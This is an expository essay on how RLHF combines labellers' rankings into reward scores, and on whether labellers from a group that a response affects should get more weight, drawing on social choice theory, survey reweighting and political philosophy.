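# Weighting labellers' preferences by the group a response affects

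## How labellers' rankings become one score for each response

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to write by predicting text. They then learn how to answer people, partly from human judgements. A developer shows several responses to the same prompt to a labeller, usually a paid contractor, who picks the better ones. A second model learns from thousands of these choices to score any response, and the developer trains the language model to write responses that score well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

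Labellers often disagree, sometimes because they value different things. Two careful people can read the same joke about a religious minority and differ over whether a chatbot should tell it. Because each response ends up with a single score, training has to settle such disagreements, and it ordinarily does so by something close to a head count. One proposal is to give labellers from a group more weight when a response affects that group more than others. Alternatives are to count everyone equally, protect whichever group fares worst, or keep the groups' rankings separate.

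### From comparisons to scores

The best-known early account of the method is OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how the company turned the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. For about 33,000 prompts, labellers then ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. A ranking of four responses contains six comparisons (judgements that one of two responses is better), and a ranking of nine contains 36. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, a language model modified to take a prompt and a response and output one number. Finally, the language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a learning algorithm made high-scoring answers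 more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Labellers preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT to those of a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size.

The reward model rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of response A. The Bradley–Terry model takes the probability that a labeller prefers A to B to be

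P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means A wins about 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means about 95%.

Training looks for the scores that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. For each comparison it computes a loss,

loss = −ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser)),

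which is small when the scores made the labeller's choice look likely and large when they made it look unlikely. If the scores gave the choice a 95% chance, the loss is about 0.05; if they gave it 5%, the loss is about 3. Training adds up the losses over all comparisons and adjusts the reward model to bring the total down.

The formula includes the winning and losing responses but not the labeller. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the labeller's identity "hidden context" because it shapes the choices but the reward model never receives it. They imagine a company that trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college and asks its customers which answers they find helpful. Most of the customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from poor families, so the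 chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users gain slightly, but the poorer students lose advice they needed to work out how to pay for college, even though nobody makes a mistake and the training works as designed.

### One comparison, a hundred labellers

In a made-up example, a hundred labellers compare responses A and B to a prompt about a minority. Ten of them belong to that minority (the members) and ninety do not (the non-members).

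| | Prefer A | Prefer B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 members | 2 | 8 |
| 90 non-members | 60 | 30 |
| All 100 labellers | 62 | 38 |

If all labellers' preferences count equally, A wins by 62 to 38, although four in five members of the minority prefer B. Most of B's support comes from non-members because there are so many more of them.

*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) gives the best-fitting gap between the scores for a single pair of responses. If a share p of labellers prefers A, the loss is smallest when the Bradley–Terry probability equals p, so the gap is ln(p / (1 − p)). Here that is ln(62/38), or about 0.49 in A's favour. The eight members who chose B lowered the gap a little, by exactly as much as any other eight labellers would have.

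Even with a gap as small as 0.49, the finished chatbot may rarely give B, depending on the last step of training. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, in the ideal case, the trained model's probability of giving a response is proportional to its probability before this step times exp(β × score). The developer chooses β, and a larger β lets the model move further from its starting point. Suppose the model began equally likely to give A or B. With β at 1, it ends up giving A 62% of the time, which matches the labellers. With β at 10, it gives A more than 99% of the time. A moderate majority among labellers can therefore become a near-certainty in the product, and people who preferred B may hardly ever see it.

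### The scores as an election result

With two responses, the one that more labellers prefer gets the higher score. With more than two, Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry training on mixed comparisons ranks the responses by Borda count. This voting rule, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, ranks each option by how often, on average, people prefer it to the other options. Halpern and colleagues trace the central identity behind this result to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

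The derivation is short. Fix a prompt, and suppose that for every pair of responses y and z we know the share P(y over z) of labellers who prefer y, that all pairs count equally, and that the reward model may give each response any score it likes. At the lowest point of the loss, nudging the score r(y) up or down makes no difference. Setting the slope to zero gives, for every y,

the sum over z of P(y over z) = the sum over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)).

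The left side is y's Borda count, up to a constant factor. The right side is the number of contests y would be expected to win if the fitted scores were true. Adding one half to both sides, as though y had tied with itself, makes the right side the same increasing function of r(y) for every response. Ranking the responses by score therefore gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a five-person example in which the top-scoring option would lose a direct vote. Two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Red collects seven pairwise preferences, blue six and green two, so red comes first, even though three of the five people prefer blue to either other colour. The Bradley–Terry scores work out at about 1.55 for red and 1.24 for blue, with green set at zero. Red wins because nobody puts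 it last. Halpern and colleagues say that a response does well under Borda if it is broadly acceptable against many alternatives, and badly if it divides people, even where it would win a direct contest. This could help or harm a minority. Borda may spare it a response that a narrow majority likes and everyone else detests, but it also marks down the response that the minority cares about if most others find it unappealing.

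Before training, many developers keep only the majority label for each pair that several labellers have judged, meaning the verdict that most of them gave. Every share P(y over z) then becomes 1 or 0, so adding up a response's shares counts the pairwise contests it wins. Ranking responses by this count is called the Copeland rule, and Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that training on majority labels ranks responses this way. In the colour example, blue wins two contests, red one and green none, so blue now comes first.

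Reducing the hundred labellers' choices to one majority label does not change the winner, since A wins the only comparison under either rule, but it does change the gap between the two scores. The training data now contain one label, "A is better", which looks the same as if all hundred people had agreed. An and colleagues show that no finite gap is best for a unanimous label, because the loss keeps falling as the scores move further apart, and only an added constraint, such as a penalty on large scores, stops them. The preferences of the 38 labellers who chose B, including the eight members, no longer affect the scores.

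Experiments suggest that training on every label separately may not fix this, although in theory it should bring the gap back to 0.49. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, trained reward models both on majority labels and on all the individual labels, then tested them on pairs over which labellers had split. Both ways of training produced score gaps much like those for pairs on which labellers agreed. In one comparison, a model that learned from the combined labels to predict scores on a five-point scale put the two responses 1.57 points apart where labellers agreed and 1.22 points apart where they were divided. A likely reason is that a reward model scores a response from its text, without access to the votes, and the text may give little sign that labellers would disagree about it.

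That guessing is also why the Borda result only approximates real training. The proof needs full data and a score for each response that can vary independently of the others. Real labellers see a tiny sample of possible responses, and a single network has to score them all, so changing one score shifts others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that a simple reward model that adds up fixed features of a response with learned weights cannot reproduce the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues explain that the same kind of model can even rank one response above another when every labeller preferred the second. More broadly, elections and RLHF differ in ways that affect how the classical theorems carry over, as *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) warns. Voters usually face a fixed list of candidates, while a chatbot must answer prompts that no labeller ever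 saw. Prompts about a small minority are presumably rare in the data, so the scores of responses to them will depend heavily on labellers' choices for other prompts.

The comparison with voting is still useful, because pooling labels applies some rule for combining them even if nobody chose one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that a model trained on the pooled labels of unrepresentative contractors follows this implicit rule rather than the preferences of society.

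### The suggestion of 2022

The idea of weighting the affected group goes back, in this setting, to one sentence in the InstructGPT paper. For that paper, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, choosing people who did well on a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they recognised sensitive content. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Any two of them agreed on a comparison about 73% of the time, so a different contractor would have given a different answer more than a quarter of the time. Ouyang and colleagues still considered this agreement high for such a hard task, and it was close to the rate at which researchers had agreed with one another in an earlier project on summaries.

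The team also checked whether the model had learned only its own labellers' preferences. Reward models trained on rankings from four-fifths of the labellers predicted the choices of the remaining fifth 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labellers they were trained on. This small drop is fair evidence that the labellers had similar preferences, but weak evidence about the preferences of people unlike them.

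Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their contractors were clearly not representative of everyone who would use the models or be affected by them. They added that, where labellers disagree, following the average labeller may be undesirable. For example, when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, developers "may want" to give more weight to the preferences of labellers who belong to that group. They did not test this proposal or say how much more weight to give or how to tell which group a text affects. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, also write that the weights of different stakeholder groups may need adjusting at each stage of a system's development, and they want a democratic process to settle those weights.

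The InstructGPT data would have been poorly suited to such a test anyway, because the team saved money by having only one contractor judge most comparisons. If one labeller drawn at random from the hundred had judged A against B, there would have been a 62% chance of the label "A is better" and a 38% chance of the opposite, and the data would not have shown that labellers disagreed. The chance that the labeller was a member would have been one in ten. A weight could still have made a member's comparisons count for more in the total loss, but only if the team had hired members. A group that makes up 2% of the population would have, on average, fewer than one labeller among 40, and a weight has no effect when there are no comparisons from members.

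Xiao and colleagues noticed that when each comparison has only one labeller, ordinary training already follows the Copeland rule, because each pair has a share of 1 or 0, as it would after a majority vote. They regard this as largely a side effect of saving money on labellers. Developers who want to weight preferences would have to pay for several labellers per comparison to see who disagrees with whom. This shifts the rule to Borda unless they first replace each pair's labels with the majority choice, so they may change the voting rule without meaning to.

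### Why labellers disagree

Whether to weight labellers' preferences when they disagree depends on why they disagree. A labeller may have made an error, for example because she was tired or missed a false statement halfway down a long answer. Labellers may also have read the task differently and so judged the responses against different requests. Or they may have understood the task and the responses in the same way but wanted different things.

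The remedy depends on why the labellers disagree. Random errors average out as more people judge the same pair, and a clearer prompt or better instructions can reduce differences in interpretation. If the labellers want different things, adding more of them only measures the split more precisely, and someone has to choose an aggregation rule, a procedure for combining the many rankings into one. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on labeller disagreement, makes a related distinction between random variation and systematic variation, which a model can in principle learn. The survey also warns that the sources of disagreement mix, since people may interpret an ambiguous sentence differently depending on the group they belong to.

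Zhang and colleagues provide the best count of how common each cause of disagreement is. They studied two collections of comparisons and found clear disagreement in 39% of pairs in MultiPref, which has four labellers per pair, and 24% in HelpSteer2, which has three to five. They then read samples of the disputed pairs and noted the causes, often more than one per pair. Mistakes in the responses, which labellers can miss or weigh differently, contributed to 14% of the disputed MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Unclear tasks contributed to about a fifth of each. For example, one prompt told the model to pretend to be a database server. One response described itself as a server and the other began to act like one, and either is a fair reading of the prompt.

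So most disagreement is not error. Zhang and colleagues stress this because standard training treats the dissenting label as noise. But much of the disagreement is about style rather than weighty values. The most common cause by far was length. In 38% of the disputed pairs in one collection and 44% in the other, labellers differed over how much detail they wanted. Formatting and literary taste were also common causes. These are real differences in what people want, but no group has a special claim to decide them. Disputes over when a chatbot should refuse look closer to what the 2022 suggestion was meant to address. In MultiPref, 16% of the disputed pairs involved a refusal on safety grounds, as when one response rejected the physical punishment of pets and the other listed acceptable forms of it. In another 20%, both responses declined or pushed back and labellers differed over which did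 so better; one such prompt asked why Latinos were privileged. Neither kind appeared in the HelpSteer2 sample. This evidence suggests that weighting by affected group would apply to a minority of disagreements, and the size of that minority would depend heavily on what people ask the chatbot.

The table of a hundred labellers doesn't show why members and non-members disagreed, but it does let us set aside random error. If the labellers had made only random mistakes, both groups would have chosen B at about the same rate, and a split as lopsided as eight out of ten would occur among the members less than once in a hundred tries. The two groups therefore differ systematically, though not necessarily in their values. If response A contained a word that members know as a slur and most non-members take for harmless slang, the labellers might all want the same thing from a chatbot and still produce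 these numbers.

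## The case for counting every labeller equally

The simplest way to settle the vote between A and B is to let A's 62–38 win stand, even though most members preferred B. Equal counting most needs a defence when all hundred labellers understood both responses and the two groups want different things from a chatbot, and there is a good defence even then.

### Why an equal say

Philosophers usually defend an equal say for situations like this, in which people who disagree have to live with a single outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy describes several versions of the argument. Peter Singer argued that anyone who insists on getting their way over a shared matter in effect claims to be its dictator. Not everyone can be dictator, and equal votes are a fair compromise because each person gives up as much as the others do. Thomas Christiano argued that because people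 have fallible and biased ideas of their own and others' interests, they need a procedure that they can see treats them as equals, such as a vote in which everyone counts once. Niko Kolodny argued that unequal political power gives some people a higher social rank than others. His argument depends on the power to use force, so it applies least well to a chatbot.

Christiano's argument carries over best, because to weight a group, a developer must judge how much a response matters to people whose lives may be very different from the developer's own, and Christiano expects people to get that kind of judgement wrong. If every labeller counts equally, nobody has to decide whether a joke about a religion affects its believers, its former believers or their neighbours, or by how much. Equal counting also applies to the many disputes over length and formatting, where there is no affected group.

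A weakness of this argument is that labellers are not citizens. The contractors behind InstructGPT had no claim of their own to govern a chatbot that millions of people use. If their judgements should count equally, it is because they represent everyone else, which they do well only if they resemble everyone else. The best version of the view is therefore that labelling is a survey, which should give equal weight to each person it represents.

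If labelling is treated as a survey, counting every labeller equally estimates the share of the population that prefers each response. If the hundred labellers were a random sample, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way, so a majority of the population would very probably prefer A too. More labellers would narrow the margin. With a group weight of six, each member's judgement counts as much as six non-members' judgements. B then wins by 78 to 72, which is the result to expect if members made up 40% of the population rather than 10%. Anyone who uses this weight has to explain why the preferences of a population that doesn't exist should decide the outcome.

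### May's theorem

There is also a formal argument. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that only majority rule meets four conditions when people choose between two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the conditions, which in plain words are:

- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
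- Anonymity: if people trade votes with one another, the result stays the same.
- Neutrality: if everyone switches sides, the result switches too.
- Positive responsiveness: if an option is tied or winning and someone moves towards it, that option wins.

The proof can be illustrated with a hundred voters split 50–50 between A and B. If they all switch sides, the split is still 50–50, so by anonymity the result is the same as before, and by neutrality it is the opposite. Only a tie satisfies both. If one voter then moves to A, positive responsiveness makes A the winner, and A still wins if more voters follow. A therefore wins whenever it has more than half the votes, and by neutrality the same is true of B.

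Anonymity rules out group weights because it requires that the winner stay the same when two labellers trade votes. With a group weight of six, B led by 78 to 72. If one member who chose B trades votes with one non-member who chose A, A leads the weighted count by 77 to 73, even though the head count is still 62 to 38 for A.

May wrote of anonymity that "a more usual label is equality", but Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues (2018) argue in *Equitable Voting Rules* that people can have equal roles without anonymity. In their example, nine voters are divided into three counties of three. Each county elects a representative by majority, and the representatives then decide by majority. Trading votes across county lines can change the result, so the rule breaks anonymity, yet no voter has a special position. Their weaker condition requires that, for any two voters, the whole electorate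 can be reshuffled so that one takes the other's place and the result stays the same, whatever the votes.

In a single comparison, a group weight also fails this weaker test, because any reshuffling of labellers that puts a member in a non-member's place changes some results. This is true even if the rule refers only to "the affected group" and names nobody. Bartholdi and colleagues give the example of a committee whose rules let "the chair" decide, which gives the chair a special role without naming anyone. A defender of weighting could fairly reply that the special role passes from group to group as the prompts change, although people who belong to no recognised group would never have it.

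May's theorem covers only two options. With three or more, Borda and Copeland both respect anonymity but can pick different winners, as they did with the three colours. *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (2023) adds conditions and arrives at yet another rule. May's theorem also assumes anonymity without justifying it, so it will not persuade anyone who thinks that people with more at stake should have more say.

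### Correcting the sample

If the aim is to count the population equally, a developer may have to weight labellers unequally. Suppose that only five of the hundred labellers had been members, although members make up 10% of the population. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, apply the survey researcher's standard remedy, which gives each labeller the weight

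weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the labellers.

Each member would get a weight of 0.10/0.05 = 2, and each non-member 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. If four in five members and one in three non-members preferred B, as in the running example, B's support would average 35.7% in the uncorrected pool and 38%, the true figure, after correction. Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023), in *Mitigating Voter Attribute Bias for Fair Opinion Aggregation*, proved that this kind of weighted vote is right on average, however unbalanced the pool, as long as the labellers from each group are typical of it.

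A defender of equal counting can accept this kind of weight because it gives each group only its population share. Ueda and colleagues' formula doesn't guarantee that result, since it works for any target. The target they use is a panel with equal numbers from two groups, such as men and women. If that target were applied to a minority of 10%, each member would count nine times as much as a non-member, and B would win with 57%. Whether a weight corrects a sample or favours a group therefore depends on the target. A census can show whether a weight matches the population, but giving a group more than its population share needs a separate argument.

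Eckman and colleagues tested the correction in a simulation where half the population was quick to find tweets offensive and half was slow to. They trained classifiers on pools with too few of the quick labellers, then corrected one pool by duplicating those labellers' judgements. Without the correction, the classifiers' probabilities differed from the share of the population that would apply each label, and the gap grew as the two halves differed more. With it, the probabilities were about as good as those from a representative pool. The accuracy of the yes-or-no verdicts hardly changed in either case, so a developer who checked only verdicts could miss the problem. For hate speech, which was rare in the data, the correction did not help overall, though it showed signs of helping on disputed tweets.

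Reweighting also can't fix some problems that a better sample would. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) points out that reweighting leaves differences within each category untouched. If the members of a group who take labelling work are younger or spend more time online than other members, doubling their weight doubles their influence without making them more typical of the group.

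Unequal weights also make the result less precise. The usual measure is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If a group makes up 10% of the population but only five of 100 labellers, correcting for the shortfall reduces the effective sample size to 95. If the group has ten of the 100 labellers and each counts six times as much as anyone else, the effective sample size falls to 50.

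### Training on a representative panel

The most direct test of this approach on language models is DemPO, a method that Sana, Wu and Wells introduced in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026). It borrows sortition, the procedure that organisers of citizens' assemblies use to pick participants by lot. A program builds a lottery over the panels of labellers that match the population on chosen characteristics. The program chooses the lottery that maximises the lowest chance of selection any labeller has, then the second lowest, and so on.

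Sana and colleagues used the lottery in two ways. For the Hard Panel, they drew one panel and trained only on its members' comparisons. For the Soft Panel, they kept every labeller and weighted each by the chance of selection. The Soft Panel's loss equals the Hard Panel's loss averaged over all possible draws. Both are the sum of π × L over all labellers, divided by k, where L is a labeller's average loss, π is that labeller's chance of selection and k is the size of the panel.

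The comparisons came from PRISM, a public dataset that records labellers' backgrounds. The panel had to match American adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, and 145 was the largest size that could. The team trained Llama models of three sizes directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. They then tested the models against 75 principles that about 1,000 broadly representative American adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers, five times per question. For the largest model, with eight billion parameters, the results were:

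| Training data | Labellers | Comparisons | Rivals beaten, on average, out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 1.49 |
| All of PRISM, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| PRISM's own US-representative subset | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |

The order was the same for the smaller models. In direct comparisons at the largest size, the Soft Panel beat unweighted training 52.0% of the time. The Hard Panel beat unweighted training 61.8% of the time and PRISM's own subset 57.6% of the time.

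The 52% figure better measures the effect of weighting, because both models learned from the same comparisons. The gain is small, and demographic weights may not explain all of it, because the Soft Panel also divides each labeller's influence by the number of comparisons they supplied. Ordinary training counts every comparison equally, so a labeller who judged a hundred pairs has ten times the influence of one who judged ten. A developer who wanted to count labellers equally would first have to correct for the number of comparisons each one supplied.

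The Hard Panel's larger lead is harder to interpret. The Soft Panel has the same loss as the average Hard Panel, so better representation should help both. The Hard Panel's model was trained on each comparison about ten times as often, because every model received the same amount of training on very different amounts of data. Sana and colleagues shortened its training to check for this, and the models' ranking stayed the same. But they trained on only one draw of the panel, and none of the five conditions used 145 labellers picked without quotas, so luck or the smaller dataset could account for some of the lead. Only 56 of the 145 were in the United States, which is another example of the problem of differences within categories, since a Briton of the right age and religion filled an American's place.

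DemPO provides modest evidence that a more representative count moves a model towards principles that the public endorses. Those principles came from a vote of the general public, so the test could not show whether any minority was better off.

### What majority labels lose

Critics of equal counting object that it repeatedly loses the views of the same groups. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a survey of research on labelling, describes majority voting as a primary place where discrimination occurs. According to the survey, the largest group's labels overwrite the experience of smaller groups, typically leaving a Western, white and male perspective.

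*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) measured how often individual labellers agreed with the majority label in a collection of about 14,000 texts that 1,481 people had labelled as positive or negative. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, White labellers averaged 0.42 and Black labellers 0.37, a statistically significant difference. Political moderates averaged 0.42, conservatives 0.40 and liberals 0.38, but these differences were not significant, and neither was the difference between men and women.

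This is evidence that majority labels can fit one racial group better than another, but the difference is small compared with the variation within each group (a standard deviation of about 0.26). Roughly a third of all labellers had very low agreement with the majority, and race explains little about which labellers these were. The labellers were also judging the tone of a text, so the result is weak evidence about content that harms a particular group.

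*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) infers the rules by which different groups judge content unsafe. For most demographic groups, these rules picked out content that the group considered unsafe but the majority had labelled safe. The rules captured less of the disagreement of Gen Z, graduates, women and white people, who were the majority groups in their categories. Majority labels seem to follow whichever groups are most numerous in the pool, which here included women, so the male perspective in *The Consensus Trap* is not inevitable.

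*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) reports the largest recent numbers, which need the most careful reading. It reanalyses HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts. Three labellers had marked each post as hateful, offensive or normal. They disagreed on almost half of the posts, and in 43% of the disputed test posts they disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive. The team trained one classifier on majority labels, one on the share of labellers who chose each label, and one that learned to imitate 106 labellers separately and averaged the results. The first two were right on about 80% of the posts on which labellers agreed and 58% of the disputed ones, a gap of 22 points. The third had a gap of 28 points.

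These gaps measure how much worse a classifier does on disputed posts, not differences between groups of people, despite the paper's title. Some drop is expected even if no group loses out, because a two-to-one vote is an unreliable standard of correctness. HateXplain has no information on labellers' backgrounds, so nobody can tell whether the outvoted labellers belonged to the groups under attack. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate different standards from noise with three labellers per post. However, they found that in 58% of the pairs of labellers who split between hateful and offensive, the two had highlighted largely the same words as their reason, which hints that the disagreement was real.

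### Whether better counting is enough

Defenders of equal counting can accept most of these findings and attribute them to other causes. A majority label discards the losing votes, but equal counting does not require a majority label. Training could keep all hundred judgements and aim for a 62–38 split. If the pool has too few members of a group, the developer can recruit more or correct the weights. Prabhakaran and colleagues recommended releasing every labeller's labels and background, which is compatible with giving each labeller one vote.

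HateXplain gives this reply limited support. Training on the share of labellers who chose each label did not narrow the accuracy gap, but accuracy is a poor test of the reply because it measures only how often a classifier picks the winning label, not how well it estimates the split. Training on shares did make the classifier slightly less confident where people disagreed. When the classifiers were wrong about posts on the border between hateful and offensive, the one trained on shares had an average confidence of 65%, against 71% for the one trained on majority labels.

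The running example is a harder test because its sample is representative. Members are 10% of both the labellers and the population, and every vote is on record. Hiring ten thousand labellers would only confirm that 62% of people prefer A. Even if all ten members had chosen B, A would have won by 60 to 40. If each group's preferences stay the same, B wins a head count only when members make up more than about 36% of the population. Better sampling and fuller records can ensure that a minority's votes are counted, but they cannot make a small minority win.

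Whether that is a fault depends on how often it happens. Every vote has losers, and a group that loses some votes and wins others has little to complain about. Christiano's own theory makes an exception for persistent minorities, which are groups that always lose. He argues that a procedure under which a group never gets its way no longer publicly treats its members as equals, even if the majority means well, and that institutions should prevent this.

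The minority in the example is probably not a persistent minority across all of a chatbot's training data. When labellers disagree about length or tone, its members presumably fall on both sides and win about as often as anyone else. They may still lose nearly every comparison that concerns their own group. Equal counting therefore passes Christiano's test, the standard that supports it, if equality is judged over all comparisons, but it can fail if equality must also hold for the prompts about the minority.

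## The case for weighting by what people have at stake

The comparisons that a minority loses may matter more to it than those it wins, and a head count doesn't reflect that difference. In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey write that power "in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes." A person's stakes are how much they stand to gain or lose depending on which option wins.

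### When equal votes are fair

Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept equal votes where people have roughly equal stakes, as citizens do in a national election, because votes proportional to stakes are then equal too. The same is presumably true when labellers choose between a long answer and a short one. Where stakes differ widely, Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that equal power disrespects the people who must submit to the will of "the unconcerned or the less concerned". They are answering Christiano, who derives equal votes from the equal consideration of everyone's interests. They reply that a vote does not give everyone's interests equal consideration if many people with little to lose can outvote a few with a great deal to lose.

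Another argument for weighting by stakes is that nobody consistently gives everyone equal power over decisions. A town settles its own local affairs although the rest of the country outnumbers it, which amounts to giving everyone outside the town a weight of zero. Human rights keep the majority from deciding what a person may think or where she must live, since she is the only one with a stake. These examples support all-or-nothing weights better than graded ones, because drawing a town boundary requires only the judgement that outsiders have little at stake, while giving a group a weight of six or ten requires an estimate of how much more its members have at stake.

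Brighouse and Fleurbaey's test rules out some reasons for unequal votes. They call John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes unacceptable, because they think experts should influence a decision by persuading voters (the next section covers weights based on knowledge). Feeling strongly about an issue doesn't justify extra votes either, because a person's stake depends on their interests.

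Brighouse and Fleurbaey derive their principle from a more basic one, that everyone's interests should be effectively represented in proportion to their stakes. People who cannot represent themselves, such as young children, need trustees, who then cast a larger vote. On this reading, a labeller from the minority who never uses the chatbot can still be given extra weight, because that weight belongs to the people the labeller represents.

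### The argument from autonomy

Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, reach a similar view from the all-affected principle, which holds that people should have a say in a decision if and only if it affects their interests. They think the purpose of the principle is to protect personal autonomy. On their view, people should direct their own lives, and where a decision has to be collective, they should at least share in making it. It would be odd, they argue, if a person had the same say in a decision that could ruin her life as in one she would hardly notice.

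They illustrate this with three people voting on three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to one person, who wants it, and slightly to the other two, who don't. The table adds names and invented stakes (in brackets).

| | Proposal X | Proposal Y | Proposal Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes (10) | No (1) | No (1) |
| Ben | No (1) | Yes (10) | No (1) |
| Carla | No (1) | No (1) | Yes (10) |
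| Result with equal votes | No, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |
| Result with votes weighted by stakes | Yes, 10 to 2 | Yes, 10 to 2 | Yes, 10 to 2 |

With equal votes, Anna wins on Y and Z, which are worth 1 each to her, and loses on X, which is worth 10. Weighted votes reverse all three results. Ben and Carla are in the same position, so all three people would rather have every proposal pass than have every proposal fail, but equal votes defeat every proposal. Brighouse and Fleurbaey describe this as a known paradox of referendums. It arises because a different majority forms on each issue, and here each majority is made up of the people who care least about that issue.

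The example is deliberately simple. Each person is the most affected by one decision, and has more at stake in it than the other two combined. If Anna's stake in X were only 1.5, she would lose by 2 to 1.5. Angell and Huseby accept such results. They do not want to maximise autonomy at any cost, since that could justify taking the vote from a few people to give many others more control. They claim only that a person's say in a decision should rise in proportion to how much it affects her, compared with how much it affects everyone else.

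Angell (2024) has since applied the argument to a whole group. *Should We Increase Young People's Voting Power?* argues that democracies have reason to give their younger members more voting power, partly because a decision can affect people to different degrees.

### Three ways to set the weights

Angell and Huseby call their view the independent proportionality criterion. "Independent" means that a person's weight in one decision does not depend on her weight in others, so someone deeply affected by many decisions has a large say in all of them. The InstructGPT paper's suggestion is independent in the same sense, because it would set weights separately for each text.

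Goodin and Tanasoca (2014), in *Double Voting*, hold instead that everyone should have equal power over the world through voting. Angell and Huseby report that, under this proposal, each person gets the same fixed amount of voting power and divides it among the decisions that affect them, in fractions that add up to one. A person with property in Australia and the United States could vote in both countries, but with only part of a vote in each. Anna, Ben and Carla's three proposals still pass under this scheme if each person spends ten-twelfths of a vote on the proposal they care about and one-twelfth on each of the others.

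The two criteria give different results when some people have more at stake overall. Suppose a chatbot's training data contain ten prompts that concern one minority and a thousand that concern another. If every member has the same total say and spreads it evenly over those prompts, a member of the second minority has a hundredth as much say on each prompt as a member of the first, even where a response would hurt both groups equally. Angell and Huseby object to this kind of result. They imagine a Frenchman and a Swede who each fall in love with someone in Australia and so acquire the same interest in its border rules. Goodin and Tanasoca would give the Frenchman less say there, because his vote in France, a nuclear power, already gives him more power over the world than the Swede has. Angell and Huseby call this "resource fetishism" because it equalises votes for their own sake and ignores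 what people need them for.

The third criterion, from Brighouse and Fleurbaey, gives extra weight to the badly off. Angell and Huseby take it to measure a person's stake by how far she falls short of what justice entitles her to. They object that someone slightly worse off than he should be would then outvote someone whose life plans depend on the decision. This would be a serious flaw, but the formula in Brighouse and Fleurbaey does not have it. For a choice between options x and y, person i gets the weight

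|f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|,

where I(x) is how well off x would leave that person and f is a function that rises more slowly the better off someone is. Take f to be the square root. Someone who would fall from 16 to 9 gets a weight of 4 − 3 = 1. Someone who would fall from 100 to 93 loses just as much but gets a weight of only about 0.36. A person whom the decision does not affect gets no weight at all, however poor they are.

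Angell and Huseby's other objections do apply to this formula. A badly off voter may support a policy that makes him worse off, which would increase his weight at the next vote and help to keep the policy in place. People also disagree about how much priority the worst-off deserve, so whoever chooses f settles part of that dispute before anyone votes. It is already hard for a developer to judge how much a response affects a group, and this criterion also requires judging how badly off the group is.

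### Whether the rich would have more say

Votes proportional to stakes might give power to the rich, because people who own a lot have a lot to lose. This is one reason Goodin and Tanasoca want a fixed amount instead. Brighouse and Fleurbaey answer that stakes measure human flourishing, not money, and that losing a million dollars may change little in a billionaire's life.

Angell and Huseby reply first that when a rich investor stands to gain from a new factory, other people, possibly many, have an interest in the landscape, the wildlife or cheap housing on the same site. Second, they think autonomy matters more to people who have little of it, so a small group of poor people about to lose a place central to their way of life may together have more at stake than a billionaire. They concede that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor ones. The second reply also weakens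 their case against Brighouse and Fleurbaey, because it too gives priority to the worse-off, though in autonomy rather than in welfare generally.

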